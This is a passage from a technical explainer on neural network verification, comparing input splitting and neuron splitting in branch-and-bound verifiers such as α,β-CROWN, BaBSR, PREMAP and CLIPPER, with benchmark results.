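| Inactive, 2x + 3y ≤ 0 | −x − y + 3 | −3 | 1 |

If the verifier doesn't use the constraint, its bounds are −1 and −3. It could already compute these bounds before the split, using lower lines with slopes 1 and 0, so the split doesn't improve them.

A linear program can include the constraint directly. Linear bound propagation can't, because it looks for the lowest value on a box. β-CROWN, the method behind the β in α,β-CROWN, gets around this with a multiplier, as *Closing the Loop* explains. Complete clipping uses the same device. In the active case 2x + 3y is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0

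f ≥ x + 2y + 3 − β(2x + 3y).

With β = ½ the right-hand side is ½y + 3, which is at least 1. In the inactive case the verifier adds β(2x + 3y) instead, and β = ½ again gives ½y + 3. The verifier improves β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. This search takes time in each subproblem, whereas an input split only changes one limit of the box in each half.

### What each kind of split changes

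An input split can tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer, and the verifier can benefit from it using its existing methods. It also works for any nonlinear function that the verifier can bound. But it doesn't guarantee that any neuron becomes stable.

Neuron splitting loses part of its advantage outside ReLU networks. A verifier can split a sigmoid neuron's input range in two, but the function is still curved on both parts and needs a relaxation on each, so no finite number of splits makes the bound exact.

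Fixing neurons can also produce subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose ten neurons switch at ten different values of a single input. They have 1,024 combinations of states, but only 11 occur, and the verifier has to detect that the others are impossible. Input splitting doesn't create these empty subproblems, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* counts as an advantage.

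Splitting neurons has the advantage when many neurons switch along the same slanted boundary. In the earlier example, f(x, y) = ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x) + 0.001 on the unit square, halving the inputs takes 3,067 subproblems, while fixing the two neurons one after the other takes 7. The count drops to 3 if the verifier uses the first neuron's constraint to update the second neuron's bounds, because the two neurons always have the same state.

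### Why the number of inputs matters

Consider a neuron whose input is x₁ + … + xₙ, where each xᵢ lies in [−r, r]. The sum ranges from −nr to nr. Halving one input removes r from this range of length 2nr, which is a fraction of 1/(2n):

| Inputs | Reduction from halving one input | Boxes after halving every input once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 32 |
| 784 | 0.06% | about 10²³⁶ |
| 3,072 | 0.02% | about 10⁹²⁵ |

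If a neuron weights all its inputs equally, the verifier has to halve every input to halve the neuron's range everywhere. Fixing the neuron's state does the same in one split, however many inputs there are. Real networks have unequal weights, so some pixels matter much more than others, but an image neuron usually depends on far too many pixels for input splitting to be as fast as neuron splitting.

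Input splitting works better than neuron splitting when there are few inputs with wide ranges. On a large ACAS Xu box, many of the 300 neurons can be unstable, giving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Halving each of the five inputs ten times gives about 10¹⁵ boxes, each about a thousandth as wide as the original in each dimension. A verifier needs far fewer cases than either number in practice, but the numbers show how the two searches grow.

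Narrow input ranges leave fewer neurons unstable. For one controller with 500 ReLU neurons, *Closing the Loop* reports 7 unstable neurons in an initial pass over a small set of states. These have at most 128 on/off combinations, so neuron splitting could check them all quickly, even though the system has only four state variables.

The number of inputs that can vary is a useful first guide to whether to split inputs or neurons. If a property lets only one pixel of a large photograph vary, there is only one input to split.

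### An early comparison

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compared both kinds of split on a single processor core, using these programs:

| Program | Splits | How it chooses | How it bounds hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Inputs | Widest input | Linear programs |
| BaBSB | Inputs | Trial splits | Linear programs |
| reluBaB | Neurons | First unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one | Linear programs |
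| BaBSR | Neurons | Score for every unstable neuron | Faster, looser bounds |

BaBSR's score estimates how much the bound on f would improve without the neuron's relaxation. Its main term is the gap from the closed-form rule of Anderson and colleagues, u|l|/(u + |l|), multiplied by the neuron's weight in the backward pass. BaBSR adds a correction for the neuron's bias. The score doesn't account for how splitting the neuron would change other neurons' relaxations.

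The fairest comparison of the two kinds of split is between BaB and reluBaB on ACAS Xu, because both use simple rules and the same kind of bounds. They solved similar numbers of properties, although reluBaB took less time per subproblem (1.69 seconds against 2.11). BaBSB, which uses trial splits, did much better than either. On 500 properties of a small six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, most programs finished everything in about 10 seconds, but reluBaB was much slower.

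The image tests used two networks for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs each and 1,226 and 4,804 hidden neurons. As a baseline, the researchers gave the problem to a general integer programming solver, which represents each neuron's state as a variable that is 0 or 1. They first selected easy properties, which this solver could settle within 100 seconds:

- BaBSR solved more of them than the baseline in the same time.
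- BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than the baseline.
- reluBaB, Reluplex and two other programs that split neurons solved none.

Neuron splitting alone was not enough. The input-splitting program did better than four programs that split neurons, probably because their bounds or their choices of neuron were poor. BaBSB's result also has several causes, including the 1,568 trial bounds it computes for each split of a box with 784 inputs and the slow linear programs it uses to bound the hidden neurons.

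BaBSR clearly beat the baseline on the full set of 1,000 properties for the larger network, with a time limit of one hour per property. On the smaller network, it did better than the baseline on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest. The researchers suspect that its score becomes unreliable after many splits.

A third set of tests shows that input splitting isn't always the better choice for networks with few inputs. The set contained 81 true properties of small artificial networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, built so that neurons in the same layer were highly correlated. BaB and BaBSB did worst, and the integer programming solver did best. When neurons are correlated, fixing one largely determines the others, as in the example with two identical neurons. BaBSR's score doesn't account for this effect, and a version that recomputed the limits of one layer with linear programs did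 better than BaBSR.

These programs are now old, and the largest image network had fewer than 5,000 neurons. Lu and Kumar nevertheless cite the results as evidence that neuron splitting works better on large networks, and later verifiers have followed the same division.

### What current verifiers do

The benchmarks of the verification competition cover both situations. Ladner and colleagues list the number of inputs for each one in 2026, along with the number of trained parameters:

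| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | Networks with a lattice structure | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| cGAN | Image generation | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 |
| NN4Sys | Database and video systems | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million |
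| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | about 150,000 | 138 million |

α,β-CROWN splits inputs on ACAS Xu, NN4Sys and LSNC-ReLU, as the results on clipping showed. NN4Sys includes learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored from its key. The property is that the prediction error stays within a limit over a whole range of keys. With a single input, halving the range repeatedly is an efficient way to check this.

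The table also shows that a network that processes images can have few inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the cGAN benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In this benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from one distance and four noise values, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the two distances nearly agree. It has only five inputs to split, although the picture between the two networks has thousands of pixels. VGGNet16 can have far more inputs to split, because its properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528.

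Tools differ in which splits they use and when. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, using rules such as ReCIPH, and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it relies on a graphics processor to compute bounds quickly. CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of split and, since 2025, can use clipping with either. Agate, the early prototype that gave many invalid answers in 2026, splits only inputs and bounds each box with interval arithmetic.

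NeuralSAT splits neurons and uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from the cases it has ruled out. Suppose it fixes the states of ten neurons and proves the resulting subproblem, but the proof uses only two of those states. Then no counterexample can have both of those states, so NeuralSAT can exclude the pair in the rest of the tree. Input splitting has no direct equivalent because the boxes in different branches don't overlap, so a proof for one box doesn't cover any part of another.

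The competition rankings are weak evidence of which approach is best, because they depend on the bounds, the search for counterexamples and the number of benchmarks a team entered, as well as on the splits. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, and PyRAT came third both times. NeuralSAT was second and then fourth, while CORA was fourth of seven and then sixth of thirteen. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never splits, came ninth in 2026. Many instances evidently need no split, so a poor choice between inputs and neurons matters only for the rest.

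### Describing all inputs that lead to an output

The same choice arises when the goal is to describe a set of inputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the preimage, the set of all inputs for which a network gives a certain kind of output. For a controller, this could be every position for which its output is "turn left".

PREMAP approximates the preimage from inside by computing linear lower bounds on the output inequalities. Wherever all these bounds are positive, the inequalities must hold, so that part of the box belongs to the preimage. Linear upper bounds give an approximation from outside. PREMAP then splits the region with the largest estimated error and repeats this until the approximation is close enough in volume.

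It can split inputs or neurons, but the user chooses one kind for the whole run. The rules for choosing a split also differ from those for a proof, because the goal is to cover as much volume as possible:

- For inputs, PREMAP tries every cut and takes the one whose two halves have the largest estimated covered volume.
- For neurons, it takes the one whose boundary divides the region most evenly, judged by random sample points.

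Zhang and colleagues recommend using the number of inputs to decide whether to split inputs or neurons. On a parking task with two inputs, PREMAP with input splits covered 94.5% of the preimage in 1.1 seconds on average, using 4 parts. An exact method used 13 parts and took 3,175 seconds. On a collision avoidance task, PREMAP covered 90.8% in 10.8 seconds, while computing the exact answer took 6,363 seconds.

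Wider input ranges required more parts and more time. For a network that controls a simulated lunar lander, making the range of one velocity four times as wide raised the number of parts from 18 to 97 and the running time from 14 to 76 seconds. Both runs covered about 75% of the preimage.

Neuron splitting made it possible to verify networks with image inputs. On a task with handwritten digits, using multipliers to carry the split's constraint through the network, as β-CROWN does, improved precision by up to 58.6% on average compared with only removing the split neuron's relaxation.

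PREMAP can also check whether at least a given share of a region has the required output. A positive answer is reliable with either kind of split, but only neuron splitting on piecewise linear networks is guaranteed to eventually give a definite answer, because the approximation becomes exact once every neuron is fixed.

### Splitting the states of a controlled system

A network that controls a vehicle or a robot acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a verifier from September 2026 that treats the whole process as one large network. If x_t is the state at step t and u(x_t) the controller's output, the next state is

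x_{t+1} = x_t + δ(F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε_t),

where δ is the length of a step, F describes how the system moves by itself, B determines how the control acts on it, and ε_t is a disturbance. CLIPPER chains these steps together and propagates linear bounds through them.

F is often nonlinear, so it needs a relaxation too. CLIPPER starts with known bounds on F at the points of a grid. It chooses a slope for a lower plane and shifts the plane until it lies on or below the lower bound at every grid point. It builds an upper plane in the same way. Any slope gives a valid relaxation, so CLIPPER can improve the slopes by gradient steps, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

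This lets CLIPPER split the range of a state at a later step, such as the speed after 15 steps, as well as the initial state and the neurons. In each half, everything that depends on that speed, including the controller's next input, has a smaller range. Splitting a state at step 0 is ordinary input splitting, while splitting one at a later step resembles neuron splitting because it constrains a value inside the large network.

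A rule called MUNI chooses among all these splits. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each state and each neuron, picks the one with the largest gradient, and cuts at the middle of its range or at the nearest grid line. Like the other gradient rules, MUNI only roughly estimates the effect of a large cut.

The tests used 12 problems from a 2025 competition on controlled systems. CLIPPER solved 10. It proved six of the eight true properties, and for the four false ones it computed the set of states the system can reach. CORA solved eight, and the other four tools solved between four and seven. CLIPPER was usually faster, but CORA was faster on three problems in which a vehicle turns. On one of these, CORA took 7.4 seconds and CLIPPER took 105.5. This is probably because CLIPPER encloses the reachable states in boxes, which fit poorly when the set rotates.

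A separate test measured the benefit of cutting later states. On two systems, CLIPPER either cut only the initial state or could cut any state, and it stopped after producing 96 parts:

| System | Cuts allowed | Seconds | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial state only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Any state | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Initial state only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
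| | Any state | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Cutting later states reduced the final volume by 27% and 40%, but took 25% and 15% longer. Input splitting could have made more cuts in that extra time, so the gain at equal running time is probably smaller.

MUNI never split a neuron, so these results don't show any benefit from combining state splits with neuron splits. The controllers are small and most of the relaxation error comes from the motion of the system, so splitting a state always scored higher than splitting a neuron.

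The outcome was the same for a larger controller, an emergency braking system that estimates the distance to an obstacle from a generated image. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of them needed only a simple calculation of the longest possible braking distance, with no analysis of the network. They expect the remaining 2,752 cells to require neuron splits as well.
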